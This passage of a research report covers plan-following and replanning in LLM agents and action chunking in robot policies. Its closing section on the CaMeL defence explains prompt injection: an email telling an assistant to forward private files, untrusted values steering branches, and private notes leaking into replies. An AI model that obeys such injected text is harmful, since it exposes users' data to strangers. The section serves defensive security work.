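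### Forgetting, overriding and habit

An agent can depart from its plan because the plan no longer affects its choices, because it has found a good reason to do something else, or because it is repeating a routine from training. The log may look the same in all three cases. A coding agent that skips a planned test, for example, may have forgotten the instruction, judged the bug too simple to need a test, or followed a workflow from training that doesn't include one.

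Repeating the plan every five steps tests whether agents depart from it because they forget it. These reminders raised success for all four models but clearly improved compliance only for DeepSeek-V3, so forgetting plausibly explains some of V3's departures. It doesn't explain GPT-5 mini's, since that model still covered only 71% to 75% of the four phases on average with the reminders.

The reminders must have helped the other models in some way besides making them follow the plan more closely. Liu and colleagues say the reminders stopped the agents from searching irrelevant parts of the code. A reminder of the bug report alone might have worked as well, and comparing the two reminders would show how much the plan itself contributes.

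*Remember When It Matters* (2026) calls the general problem "behavioral state decay", meaning that information an agent still has on record stops influencing its next decision. The paper proposes a separate memory process that decides when to remind the agent. Tests with parts of the system removed favoured selective reminders. Part of the cause may be the distance in the text between the plan and the decision. Okcu and colleagues could often redirect an agent's next move by changing the reasoning just before it, while a plan may be many thousands of tokens further back.

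*Plans Fade Fast* (2026) looks for signs in a model's activations that it is forgetting its plan. The researchers replay the same actions and observations with and without the plan in the agent's history, and measure how much the activations differ. A shrinking difference would suggest that the plan is losing its influence. But removing the plan also shortens the history and shifts the position of everything after it, and the agent's later thoughts may repeat parts of the plan in both versions. The researchers acknowledge that isolating the effect of the plan's content would require controls such as filler of the same length or a plan with its steps shuffled.

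The best evidence of habit comes from the setting where the plan put patching before reproduction, because Devstral-small still reproduced bugs first. In its successful runs, its score for order averaged 0.75, the score an agent would get by always keeping to the original order. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the agent choosing a more effective workflow over the one it was given, which may be right, since reproducing a bug before patching it is usually sensible. But Devstral-small also worked in this order without any plan, so a fixed routine would produce the same behaviour.

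*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* tests agents where the routine is clearly wrong, using a benchmark of 200 coding tasks in which the code needs no change, for instance because someone has already fixed the reported bug. Five recent models proposed unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling them to reproduce the bug first helped somewhat, but they then sometimes did nothing when a bug was only partly fixed.

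GPT-5 mini is the model most likely to have had good reason to override a plan, because it skipped reproduction mainly when the bug was easy. Its successful runs also followed the plan no more closely than its failed ones, which would make sense if the skipped phases were often unnecessary. But training could equally have taught it to skip tests whenever a bug report looks simple. The agents' workflows may also depend on the tasks being familiar. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, average compliance fell by 13%, and agents gave up on reproduction tests early. That comparison covers only 31 bugs, which the researchers selected because at least one of the models could fix them with the standard plan.

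Oota's data record only whether the actions matched the plan, so they can't separate the three explanations. A stronger test would edit a plan halfway through a run, changing a step the agent hasn't reached yet. If the agent carries out the new step, it must still be reading its plan. If it carries out the old step, it could be following a habit or an earlier reading of the plan, or it could have noticed the edit and treated it as a mistake. *Breaking the Chain* (2026), which edits other kinds of intermediate results that models write, raises this last possibility for edits that conflict with the original task. Because a model may take such an edit for a mistake in its prompt, the researchers varied how firmly they told it to prioritize the edited version.

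## How often an agent should stop to plan

Repeating an unchanged plan every five steps helped all four models that Liu and colleagues tested. Writing a new plan every few steps is riskier, because each new plan can send the agent in a different direction. Generating the extra text also takes more time and money.

### Never, always or every four steps

*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2026) compared planning frequencies in two games that a language model plays through text. In Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights off creatures, earning rewards for 22 achievements. In the other, a graph search, the agent moves between connected nodes to reach a target. It sees only the part of the graph near its current node and often has to turn back at dead ends.

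The researchers first used Llama-3.3-70B without further training. One version of the agent never wrote a plan, another wrote one before every action, and others wrote one every *K* steps and acted on it in between. Each new plan replaced the old one in the model's input. The table gives results for Crafter, including results for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, that the researchers trained on the game.

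| Model | When it plans | Score (maximum 1) | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no further training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, no further training | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, no further training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, imitation only | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| 8B, imitation only | When it chooses | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
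| 8B, reinforcement learning only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B, imitation, then reinforcement learning | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, imitation, then reinforcement learning | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The 70B model did best when it planned every four steps. Planning at every step took 3.4 times as many tokens and lost most of the gain. Even the full gain of 0.036 was modest, equal to less than one of the 22 achievements if they all count equally.

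The graph search suggests why planning too often does harm. The agent that planned at every step returned more often than any other to the node it had been on two steps earlier. It seems to have kept changing plans, for example by setting off towards one node, writing a plan that favoured another, and turning round. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot, so a plan seems to reduce backtracking if the agent keeps it for a while.

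Paglieri and colleagues suggest that longer texts may also distract the model. This seems less likely to be the main cause, because the agent saw only its latest plan and at most 16 past observations. Comparing the agent that always replans with one that copies out its old plan at every step would separate the two explanations, because the copying agent would write just as much without changing direction.

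The best frequency also depends on the model. Without training, Llama-3.1-8B did worse in Crafter the more often it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the graph search when it made no plan or only one at the start, perhaps because the task was easy for it. It did markedly worse in Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the marker for a plan with the markers it normally uses for its own thinking. These models are all well behind the strongest current systems, so the four-step figure means little outside this experiment.

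### Training an agent to choose when to plan

When told to plan only when necessary, the models tended to plan either at every step or not at all, so Paglieri and colleagues trained the 8B model in two stages. It first imitated 1,024 games played by the 70B model. In each game, the 70B model had planned at a regular interval, chosen at random between 2 and 12 steps. The 8B model then played Crafter itself and learned from the rewards. At each step it could write a new plan before acting or just act.

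The trained 8B model slightly outscored the best version of the 70B model and wrote 85% fewer tokens, but only the 8B model had practised the game, so this isn't a fair comparison of model sizes. It is more informative to compare the trained model, which scored 0.387, with an 8B model that went through both stages without plans and scored 0.298. The imitation stage was essential, because with reinforcement learning alone, the model that could plan did worse than the one that couldn't.

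During reinforcement learning, the agent planned less often and wrote shorter plans while its score rose. The average gap between plans, apparently measured in steps, rose from 13 after imitation to 23 after reinforcement learning. The median rose only from 12 to 14, so a few long stretches without a new plan account for much of the increase in the average.

The researchers had GPT-5 mini judge what happened to the plans. The share that the agent completed within 15 steps rose from 16% to 20%, and the share that it replaced for a good reason, such as a monster appearing, rose from 35% to 41%. If these figures are accurate, at least 39% of the trained agent's plans were neither completed in time nor replaced for a good reason. The agent may have drifted away from some of them. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* examines this kind of mismatch between a plan and its execution.

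The planning frequency an agent learns depends partly on how the researchers set up the training, so it isn't necessarily the best one for the game. In early runs, they penalised frequent planning and the agent often stopped planning entirely, so they dropped the penalty. In another test, they varied how strongly training held the model to its original behaviour. When this constraint was weakest and learning began without the usual gradual start, the agent ended up planning only once, at the beginning of each game.

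In a separate experiment, the researchers penalized the agent for each token of a plan. It planned less, but its score hardly changed. They suggest that an experienced agent has learned the planning in its weights and no longer needs to write it down. In that case, writing plans may help mainly while the agent is learning. Deleting the trained agent's plans during play would test this.

The plans can still control what the agent does. When people wrote the plans, the agent trained with reinforcement learning followed them more reliably than the versions without that training. After about 20 attempts, it also collected diamonds, which it had never done on its own.

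### When a new plan is worth the trouble

Paglieri and colleagues compare the value an agent expects from a new plan with the value it expects from continuing with the old one. Against the difference they set the tokens, the time and the instability that replanning brings. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, adds a charge for every action that the new plan changes, because people or other agents may be relying on the old one. In a simple form, the agent should replan if

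**expected gain from the revised plan > cost of deliberation + cost of abandoning work under way.**

Suppose an agent arranging a trip has booked a hotel when the best flight sells out. Keeping the current plan but taking a slower flight is worth 60. A trip to another city would be worth 75, before subtracting 3 for the effort of working out the new plan and 8 for the hotel's cancellation fee. The gain of 15 exceeds the total deduction of 11, so the agent should replan. If the cancellation fee were 13, the deduction would be 16, and the agent should keep its current plan even though it wouldn't choose that plan if it were starting fresh.

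The rule is harder to apply when the agent doesn't yet know whether a better plan exists. Suppose deliberation has only a 50% chance of finding the trip worth 75 and otherwise finds nothing better. The expected gain is now 7.5, which is less than 11, so under the rule, deliberating seems not to be worthwhile. But the agent has to pay the 8 to cancel the hotel only if it finds the better trip. Deliberation therefore brings in 0.5 × (15 − 8) = 3.5 on average and costs 3, so it is just worth doing. Deciding to deliberate is separate from deciding to switch, and an agent that treats every new plan as binding can't deliberate and then keep its old plan. The agents in Crafter came close to this, since whatever plan they wrote replaced the previous one.

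Tewari also argues that if replanning took no time or compute, the only reason to keep a plan would be that others depend on it. This is because Tewari's model assumes that a new plan is always the best one available. A language model's new plan may be worse than its old one, and the results for planning at every step suggest that this affects performance. An agent whose plans are unreliable therefore has a reason to keep one even when it works alone and can replan instantly.

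### Noticing that the plan has gone wrong

An agent can't calculate the gain from a new plan without doing much of the planning, so it needs an easily computed sign that planning will help. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tests one such sign in a shared task, where an agent replans only when its partner's behaviour contradicts what it had assumed. In one setting, this agent replanned twice per episode and got a reward of 1,533. An agent that replanned every ten steps did so 43 times and got 1,490, and one that asked a separate language model whether to replan did so 119 times and got 1,480. This fits the two-door example earlier in the report, where an agent did well by thinking again only when the signal contradicted its plan.

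Planning less often but at better times matters more in long tasks. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes how each call to the planner gets slower as the record of past events grows, which is a particular problem for robots that have to act in time.

In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined how long written reasoning stays useful. They took successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B, deleted all the reasoning after a certain turn, and asked the model to choose the later actions again. The reasoning sometimes supported only the next action and sometimes several. However, they left the original actions and observations in the record, so the model could have reproduced some actions by continuing the pattern. Deleting the earlier reasoning as well would show how much it contributed.

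They then trained the model to skip reasoning that it didn't need. This used 32% to 80% fewer reasoning tokens than ordinary training on four benchmarks, and success rates stayed within 1.4 percentage points. After reinforcement learning, the model acted without reasoning on 70% of turns in simulated science tasks but on only 6% when it answered questions by searching for information. Search results may be harder to anticipate. Unlike the agent in Crafter, this model was directly trained to skip reasoning, so it is less surprising that it came to reason less often.

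### An attractive first step

An agent can also stop to think at every step and still fail to consider where a step leads. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *step-wise greedy policy* as one that always takes the action with the highest immediate score. In the tree below, each number is the score for one step.

```
          First step     Second step     Total
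Start ─┬─ A: 3 ───────── 0               3
       ├─ B: 2 ───────── 1               3
       └─ C: 1 ───────── 9               10
```

A greedy agent takes A and ends with 3. *Beam search* keeps several partial routes open but ranks them by their scores so far. With room for two routes, it keeps A and B, drops C and also ends with 3. *Lookahead* adds up the scores of the next two steps before choosing the first, so it takes C. It would also fail if the 9 came one step later.

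Wang and colleagues tested these strategies on questions that an agent answers by moving through a network of facts, for instance from a film to its director to the director's birthplace. They gave the agent a part of the network that always contained a route to the answer. They also tested their own method, FLARE, which simulates 16 possible futures up to three steps deep. A language model compares these futures, and FLARE uses the results to choose one action. It then repeats the process from the new position.

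The accuracy figures below are averages over four models and two agent designs. Most WebQSP questions need one or two steps, and CWQ questions typically need two to four. A "trap" is a first step that scores well immediately but leads somewhere much worse than an available alternative. The last two columns cover three sets of questions.

| Strategy | Accuracy, WebQSP | Accuracy, CWQ | Took a trap first | Recovered after first error |
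|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 78.2% | 59.8% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 81.8% | 63.3% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 84.7% | 66.5% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 89.9% | 71.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

When the researchers grouped questions by the number of steps required, the accuracy of single-step choice and beam search fell quickly as steps were added, while the accuracy of lookahead fell more slowly. The averages in the table don't show this difference, since all four strategies lose about 18 points between WebQSP and CWQ. This doesn't refute the finding, because the two sets differ in more than the number of steps, but the evidence that lookahead helps is stronger than the evidence that it helps more when questions require more steps. Lookahead's better trap rates are also partly a result of the definition, because the researchers defined traps using the same immediate scores that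 the greedy policy follows.

FLARE replans after every action, although replanning that often harmed the agents in Crafter. The two results are compatible because frequent replanning does less harm in FLARE's setting. FLARE compares simulated futures using the true rules of the environment, and changing direction in a network of facts disrupts little. The agents in Crafter relied on whatever plan the model wrote.

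### Whether a chain of thought can look ahead

Wang and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is structurally different from planning. In their proof, they fix the score of each action and then construct an environment where the higher-scoring action leads to a dead end. The proof applies to any score that ignores later steps. But a model that reads the tree above can write that C gives only 1 now and 9 afterwards, and then choose C. It still chooses one action at a time, but its choice accounts for the second step, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

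The experiments don't rule this out either. In the question-answering tests, the single-step baseline is greedy by definition because it picks the action with the highest immediate score. None of the four models tested there, from the Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o families, is a reasoning model. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, a ReAct agent succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, and FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4%. The paper describes that agent as having partial lookahead. Training may instead have taught it good household routines, but the result still makes it hard to argue that an agent needs a separate search procedure to do well.

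Lookahead in a chain of thought may still be shallow or have little effect on what the agent chooses. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the moves that language models consider in their reasoning while playing four-in-a-row. The models searched less deeply than people. Once the researchers accounted for how many alternatives a model considered, the depth of its search did not help explain how well it played.

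*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a game on a three-by-three board in which a model wrote that if one player took a certain square, the other would have to block. The model chose the best move, but its reasoning also described the pieces on the board incorrectly, so it may have found the move some other way.

A better test would keep the first-step scores in a tree fixed, move the large later reward from one branch to another, and check whether the model's first step switches to the new branch. Repeating this with the reward at increasing depths would measure how far ahead the model reasons.

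## Robots that carry out several movements per decision

A robot arm may need a new command every 20 milliseconds, but the large models that control many robots take longer than that to run. Most of these robots therefore use *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a short sequence of movements, called a *chunk*, from one observation. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the policy receives a new observation. Until then, the robot runs *open-loop*, which means the policy doesn't correct the movements if something changes. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) calls the number of movements predicted the *prediction horizon* and the number carried out the *execution horizon*.

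A robot that makes 50 movements a second and carries out 25 per decision acts on its last observation for half a second. In a ten-second task, it makes 20 decisions, instead of the 500 it would make if it decided before every movement. Black and colleagues used these settings with a model that took about 90 milliseconds to respond, including the network connection. If the robot stood still during each calculation, it would wait just under 2 seconds in total with 20 decisions and about 45 seconds with 500.

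Saving time can't be the whole explanation, because chunking also helps in simulators that stop the clock while the policy computes.

### The usual reasons for chunking

Most chunking policies learn by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, and the policy is trained to predict their movements from the camera images. A small error can take the robot to a position that never came up in the demonstrations, where its next prediction will be worse. Because errors compound, a robot that makes fewer decisions should have fewer chances to go wrong. Chunking should also make movements more consistent, because a policy that makes a new choice at every step may switch back and forth between two good ways of doing something.

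Another reason is that people's movements depend on what they remember. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening a drawer. The demonstrator reaches the handle, stops for several steps, perhaps to check the grip, and then pulls. Suppose the recording contains nine nearly identical images, eight followed by "wait" and one by "pull". A policy that receives only the current image has no record of how long it has waited, so it learns to pull with a probability of one in nine at every step, including the first. It has a 15% chance of still waiting after 16 steps. A chunk can contain the whole pause and the pull that follows.

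Finally, learning to predict many movements may give the network better internal representations, even if the robot carries out only a few of them.

### Getting the benefit without following a chunk

Lazzati and colleagues tested these reasons by comparing chunking with policies that share only some of its properties. A *delayed policy* chooses one movement at every step, but from an observation made a fixed number of steps earlier. A *randomised delay ensemble* picks a new delay at random for each movement. With delays of up to nine steps, it might take movement 30 from the chunk predicted at step 27, movement 31 from the chunk predicted at step 22, and movement 32 from the latest chunk. On average, its information is as old as it would be with chunks of ten movements, but the robot doesn't carry out any one chunk from start to finish.

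The table gives success rates on simulated tasks from two benchmarks, Libero and Robomimic. The figures for chunks and fixed delays use the best lengths the researchers tried.

| Tasks | Looks before every movement | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
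| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero-90, a fixed delay beat chunking even though the robot made a decision at every step, so chunking's benefit there doesn't come from making fewer decisions. Random delays came within 3.5 points of chunking on every task, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on taking successive movements from the same chunk. Better representations explain little of the benefit. They helped when the robot carried out only the first movement of each chunk, but a policy trained only to predict movements five steps ahead did about as well as the chunking network run with the same delay.

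The demonstrators' memory does matter. In the Libero recordings, a person's movement was easiest to predict from the camera image ten steps earlier, or half a second at 20 steps per second. A policy that acts on delayed images can use this just as well as one that commits to a chunk of several movements.

Chunking also reduces compounding errors, but mainly because the robot acts on older observations. It had drifted less when it made them, so they look more like the demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues prove this for environments with smooth, fixed rules. Over *H* steps, the error of a policy that looks at every step can grow in proportion to 2^*H* in the worst case. With chunks of *k* movements, the bound is (*k* + 1)^(*H*/*k*). For 100 steps and *k* = 10, the factor falls from about 10^30 to about 10^10, though both numbers are far too large to describe a real robot. A policy that chooses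 each movement from an observation *k* steps old has the same bound as chunking, so a delay can give the same protection as a chunk.

A fixed delay still did much worse than chunks on Tool Hang. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to an ensemble effect. A chunking policy learns to predict each movement from several earlier moments, and the errors of these predictions may partly cancel out. One result fits this explanation, since combining several separately trained networks raised success on Transport from 12.6% to 41.5%. But on Tool Hang, averaging the predictions made at different moments, which is the more usual way to cancel errors, scored only 42.2%, compared with 71.8% for picking one at random. The study therefore gives better evidence against the older explanations than for this new one.

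Random delays also matched or exceeded chunking on a real robot arm that made 15 movements a second. The arm was tested on three tasks, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, with 50 trials for each method. At 50 to 60 movements a second, delayed policies no longer matched chunking, though treating each group of five movements as a single action improved them considerably. The researchers suggest that people adjust their actions only 2 to 10 times a second, so at high speeds several recorded movements belong to one human decision. Consistency within a chunk may therefore matter for a robot like the one in the opening example.

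### Why a middle length has worked best

As the execution horizon grows, success typically rises and then falls, much as the language agents in Crafter did best when they planned every four steps. It falls because a robot that looks less often reacts later. In *VLA Knows Its Limits*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that turns images and instructions into movements. They found that all the movements in a chunk draw on the same parts of the image to nearly the same degree, even though the scene will have changed by the time the robot makes the later ones.

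The rise is more puzzling because robots in reinforcement learning and classical control usually do best when they replan as often as possible. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that imitation learning differs because most imitating policies see only the last one or two camera frames, while the people they imitate remember much more.

To test this, they changed the demonstrator and kept everything else the same. In four simulated tasks, policies learned either from people or from automated experts whose movements depended only on information the policy also received. Each policy received two frames as input. With human demonstrations, a medium number of movements per decision worked best in every task. With automated experts, the policies did best when they took a new observation after every movement or nearly every one. The researchers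 then gave the automated expert in a furniture assembly task some human-like habits, including pauses whose length was hidden from the policy and repeated attempts to align a table leg. With these habits added, a medium number of movements per decision worked best again.

The failures fit this explanation. Robots that observed the scene after every movement repeatedly lined up a part without inserting it. In a simulated kitchen, one robot reaching for a light switch turned towards a stove knob and collided with something. Each movement was reasonable given two frames of video, but a robot with no record of having aligned the part can keep repeating that step.

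Compounding errors mattered mainly when data was scarce. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that imitated the automated expert did best with four movements per decision. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, more data changed the best number only slightly. This may explain an apparent conflict with Lazzati and colleagues, who found that chunking didn't help most on the tasks where people's movements depended most on the past. They had only 50 demonstrations for each Libero task, so compounding errors may have hidden the effect of the demonstrators' memory.

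If short memory is the problem, a longer memory should remove the need for long chunks. Zeng and colleagues tested this on two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and slipping a piece of paper into a tight bag. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

| Frames the policy sees | Pill: 2 movements per decision | Pill: 8 movements | Paper: 2 movements | Paper: 8 movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
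| 2 | 50% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 60% | 85% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 60% | 75% | 65% |

With 20 trials, any one of these figures could easily be off by 15 points or more. But the same reversal appears in both tasks and in the simulations. With a long enough memory, taking a new observation after every one or two movements was best or close to best in all four simulated tasks.

So a middle length seems to have an advantage because the imitating policy has too little memory, and sometimes too little data, not because of imitation in general. But more memory did not always help much. Success fell when the real robots' memory grew from 8 frames to 12, probably because a policy needs more data to learn from longer histories. In the furniture task, the best long-memory policy reached 93.2% with 1,000 automated demonstrations, only slightly better than the best two-frame policy's 90.6%.

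### Joining one chunk to the next

A robot that keeps moving while it computes has to start computing the next chunk of movements before it finishes the current one, and the two may conflict. In an example from Black and colleagues, the current chunk takes the arm over an obstacle, but the new one, which arrives seven steps later, goes underneath. Switching at that point would make the arm jerk violently. Averaging the two paths would reduce the jerk but could steer the arm towards the obstacle.

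Their method, *real-time chunking*, makes the new chunk continue the old one. It works with models that generate a chunk by starting from random numbers and refining them over several rounds. Suppose a chunk has 16 movements and the calculation takes as long as four of them:

1. The robot will make the next four movements before the new chunk is ready, so the method freezes them at their old values.
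2. It pulls the following seven movements towards their old values, strongly at first and then less and less.
3. The old chunk doesn't reach the last five movements, so the model generates them freely.

The model fills in the unfrozen movements much as an image generator fills in the missing part of a picture. The robot is fully committed to its next few movements but only loosely to those after them.

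Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on six two-armed tasks with real robots, including lighting a candle with a match, and ran ten trials for each combination of task, method and delay. Adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay didn't reduce the work the robot completed per minute with real-time chunking, while a robot that paused between chunks slowed down steadily as the delay grew. With the added delays, averaging made the arms shake so much that they triggered their protective stop. Real-time chunking also made faster progress than the pausing robot even excluding the pauses, so it probably made fewer mistakes.

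In simulation, the method always did better with shorter execution horizons, as long as the new chunk could arrive in time, so it removes one reason for carrying out long chunks. Zeng and colleagues object that tying new movements to old ones makes a robot less responsive. The frozen part can't respond to anything new, and in the real-world tests it lasted about 120 milliseconds, or 320 with the largest added delay.

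### Committing for as long as the predictions hold

The best number of movements to carry out per decision also varies within a task, since carrying a cup across a table needs less attention than setting it down. In *PACE* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026), the robot carries out each chunk of predicted movements until the movement first slows markedly, because robots often slow down before they grasp, release or touch something. It then discards the rest of the chunk and looks again. Across 50 simulated tasks, this method had an average success rate of 64.2%, compared with 57.8% for the best of three fixed lengths. On real robots, success rose from 50.7% to 70.4%, but the baseline there was weak, because it was a robot that carried out every chunk in full.

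*Commit While Futures Agree* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the predicted consequences of movements to decide how many to carry out. Different paths to a cup can end in the same successful grasp, and even nearly identical paths can end differently, one in a grasp and the other in a spill. The policy proposes three chunks, and a second network, called a *world model*, predicts what the scene will look like after each movement. The method then calculates what share of the predicted change differs between the three futures. The robot carries out a chunk up to the point where this share starts to rise faster, or for the longest stretch allowed if there is no such point. In the experiments, the robot used the chunk whose predicted future was closest to the average and carried out between 4 and 10 movements at a time.

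On 24 simulated tasks with altered starting positions and layouts, the method raised the success rate of π0.5, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, from 88.1% to 93.5%, and that of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 from 45.8% to 79.0%. On a real robot, the average success rate over two tasks rose from 67% to 72%, but with 100 trials per method, this difference could be due to chance.

Much of π0.5's gain seems to come from carrying out more movements per decision, whether or not the number adapts to the situation. The baseline always carried out five movements. Fixed lengths of eight and ten both scored 92.9%, 0.6 points below the full method. Varying the length without choosing between the three chunks scored 91.3%, and it used the maximum of ten movements in 68% of decisions. The researchers point out that no single fixed length was best in all four groups of tasks, but with 60 trials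 per group those differences are small. They compared fixed lengths only for π0.5, so carrying out more movements per decision may not explain GR00T's much larger gain.

### When the first action is enough

An agent can also use chunks to decide what to do without carrying them out. Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, study reinforcement learning from recorded behaviour, where an agent estimates how much reward each chunk leads to and picks the best one. They prove that the agent can carry out only the first action, look again and pick a new chunk, and still do nearly as well as the best possible agent. For this, the recordings have to include optimal behaviour and meet two conditions:

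- Within each source of recordings, such as one expert or one program, the situation and the first action almost determine how good the outcome is.
- Across all the recordings together, the situation and the whole chunk almost determine how good the outcome is.

The quality of an outcome here includes both the reward during the chunk and the best reward still available afterwards.

The two-door example from the start of the report shows why this works. Suppose all the recordings come from an expert who makes the first move, sees the signal and opens the correct door. Every recording ends with a reward of 10, so both conditions hold exactly. The agent learns that "first move, then red" is worth 10, because the expert opened the red door only when the signal indicated it. That estimate is wrong, since carrying out the whole chunk would earn 7 on average, less than the safe option's 8. But the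 first action is still right, because the agent earns 10 if it makes the first move and then chooses a door after seeing the signal.

If some recordings came from a person who ignored the signal, the same first move would sometimes lead to 10 and sometimes to nothing. The first condition would then fail, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

The proof also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its current situation, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that robots with two frames of memory do badly when they make a new observation after every movement.

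### Whether a chunk is a plan

A chunk of several movements is a plan by this report's definition, because it represents future actions before the robot takes them. It also trivially passes the first two tests of commitment, because anyone can read the movements in the chunk and changing them changes what the robot does.

In the random-delay experiments, the robot did almost as well when it took each movement from a different chunk, which suggests that a chunk may be little more than a batch of outputs. But mixing chunks is also harmless if they all follow much the same path, and Lazzati and colleagues report that their policies rarely produced clearly different strategies. When one chunk goes over an obstacle and the next goes under it, the movements in each chunk belong together, and mixing them can cause a collision.

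Some results also suggest that a policy doesn't predict the movements in a chunk independently. Nie and colleagues trained policies to predict chunks of different lengths and had the robot carry out only the first ten movements. Success on six tasks was 57.2% when the policy had learned to predict just those ten, and 77.9% when it had learned to predict 50. The network may choose better early movements because it represents where they lead, or the longer predictions may have given it more to learn from. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that movements throughout a chunk draw heavily on the first and last movements, which would make sense if the policy organises a chunk around where it starts and ends. They observed this in the network's attention patterns, which are weaker evidence than an intervention would be.

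A chunk is therefore best described as a very short plan, and the control program around the policy commits the robot to it. The policy forms a new plan each time it observes the scene, and the robot keeps the movements in a queue. In most systems, the plan ends when the robot has made a set number of them. Within this execution horizon, the robot carries on even if the cup has fallen over. After that, an ordinary chunking policy can start on something else, and Nie and colleagues found that new chunks often differed from the part the robot had just discarded.

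## CaMeL, a system that fixes the plan before reading outside data

A robot carries out a chunk of movements without looking because looking takes time. Some software agents avoid looking for a different reason. The text they read may contain instructions from someone other than the user. For example, an assistant that summarises a user's email reads messages from strangers, and one of those messages may contain an instruction to forward private files. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

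The ReAct loop is especially exposed. The agent writes each new thought after reading the latest result, so text in that result can change what it does next (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025, *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*). Developers can filter out such text or train models to ignore it, but these defences work only with some probability (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

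CaMeL settles the agent's steps before the agent reads anything from outside. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how its three parts divide the work:

- The **planner** is a language model that sees the user's request but never sees what the tools return. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
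- The **quarantined model** reads outside text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an address. It can't call any tools.
- The **interpreter** runs the program, calls the tools, records where each value came from and checks each call against a set of permissions.

Willison had proposed using the two models in 2023, without the interpreter's checks. Debenedetti and colleagues found a weakness in that design. If the quarantined model extracts the wrong address, an agent that follows its plan perfectly will still send a document to the wrong person.

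### One request, step by step

Suppose a user writes: "Find the time Bob suggests in his last email and put the meeting in my calendar. If I'm busy then, tell me instead." In simplified form, the planner might write this program:

```
email  = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
time   = ask_quarantined_model("What start time does this suggest?",
                               email, answer_type=Time)
events = get_calendar_events(at=time)

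if events is empty:
    create_event(title="Meeting with Bob", start=time)
else:
    tell_user("You are busy at that time.", events)
```

The planner finishes before the interpreter fetches the email. It has already fixed the tools, their order, the title of the calendar entry and the condition for creating the entry. The quarantined model fills in the value of `time` later, and that value has to be a time, so a sentence from the email can't end up there.

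The branch depends on both the calendar and the email, because the email supplies the time that the program looks up. A misleading email could put the meeting at the wrong hour, or give a busy hour so that the program creates no entry. But it could not make this program send a file, because no line of the program sends one.

The interpreter marks `email` as untrusted, along with `time`, which comes from it. A permission rule might still accept an untrusted time for a private calendar entry. If the program also took a list of guests from the email, the entry would reveal the user's plans to those guests, so a stricter rule might require either addresses the user already trusts or the user's approval. Some of these checks have to wait until the program runs. For example, an event's description is trustworthy if the user wrote it but may not be if someone else did, and the planner can't know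 in advance who wrote it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*).

The program is a contingent plan, and the interpreter, rather than either model, commits the agent to it. Unlike most of the executors that Oota and colleagues tested, the interpreter doesn't let a model ignore a step. The email also can't add lines to the program.

### What outside data can still change

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this guarantee precisely. A *control-flow plan* is a program that determines which tools the agent calls, and in what order, given what earlier calls return. An agent has *control-flow integrity* if it always follows a control-flow plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside data can affect which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

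This guarantee doesn't cover the values that pass through the program. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a plan that reads a user's private notes and an email, has the quarantined model draft a reply from both, and sends the reply. If the draft quotes the notes, the agent leaks private information while still following its plan. With CaMeL-style tags, the interpreter blocks the reply because its text derives from the notes. It blocks even a harmless draft, leaving the email unanswered, because the rule depends on the text's source, not its content.

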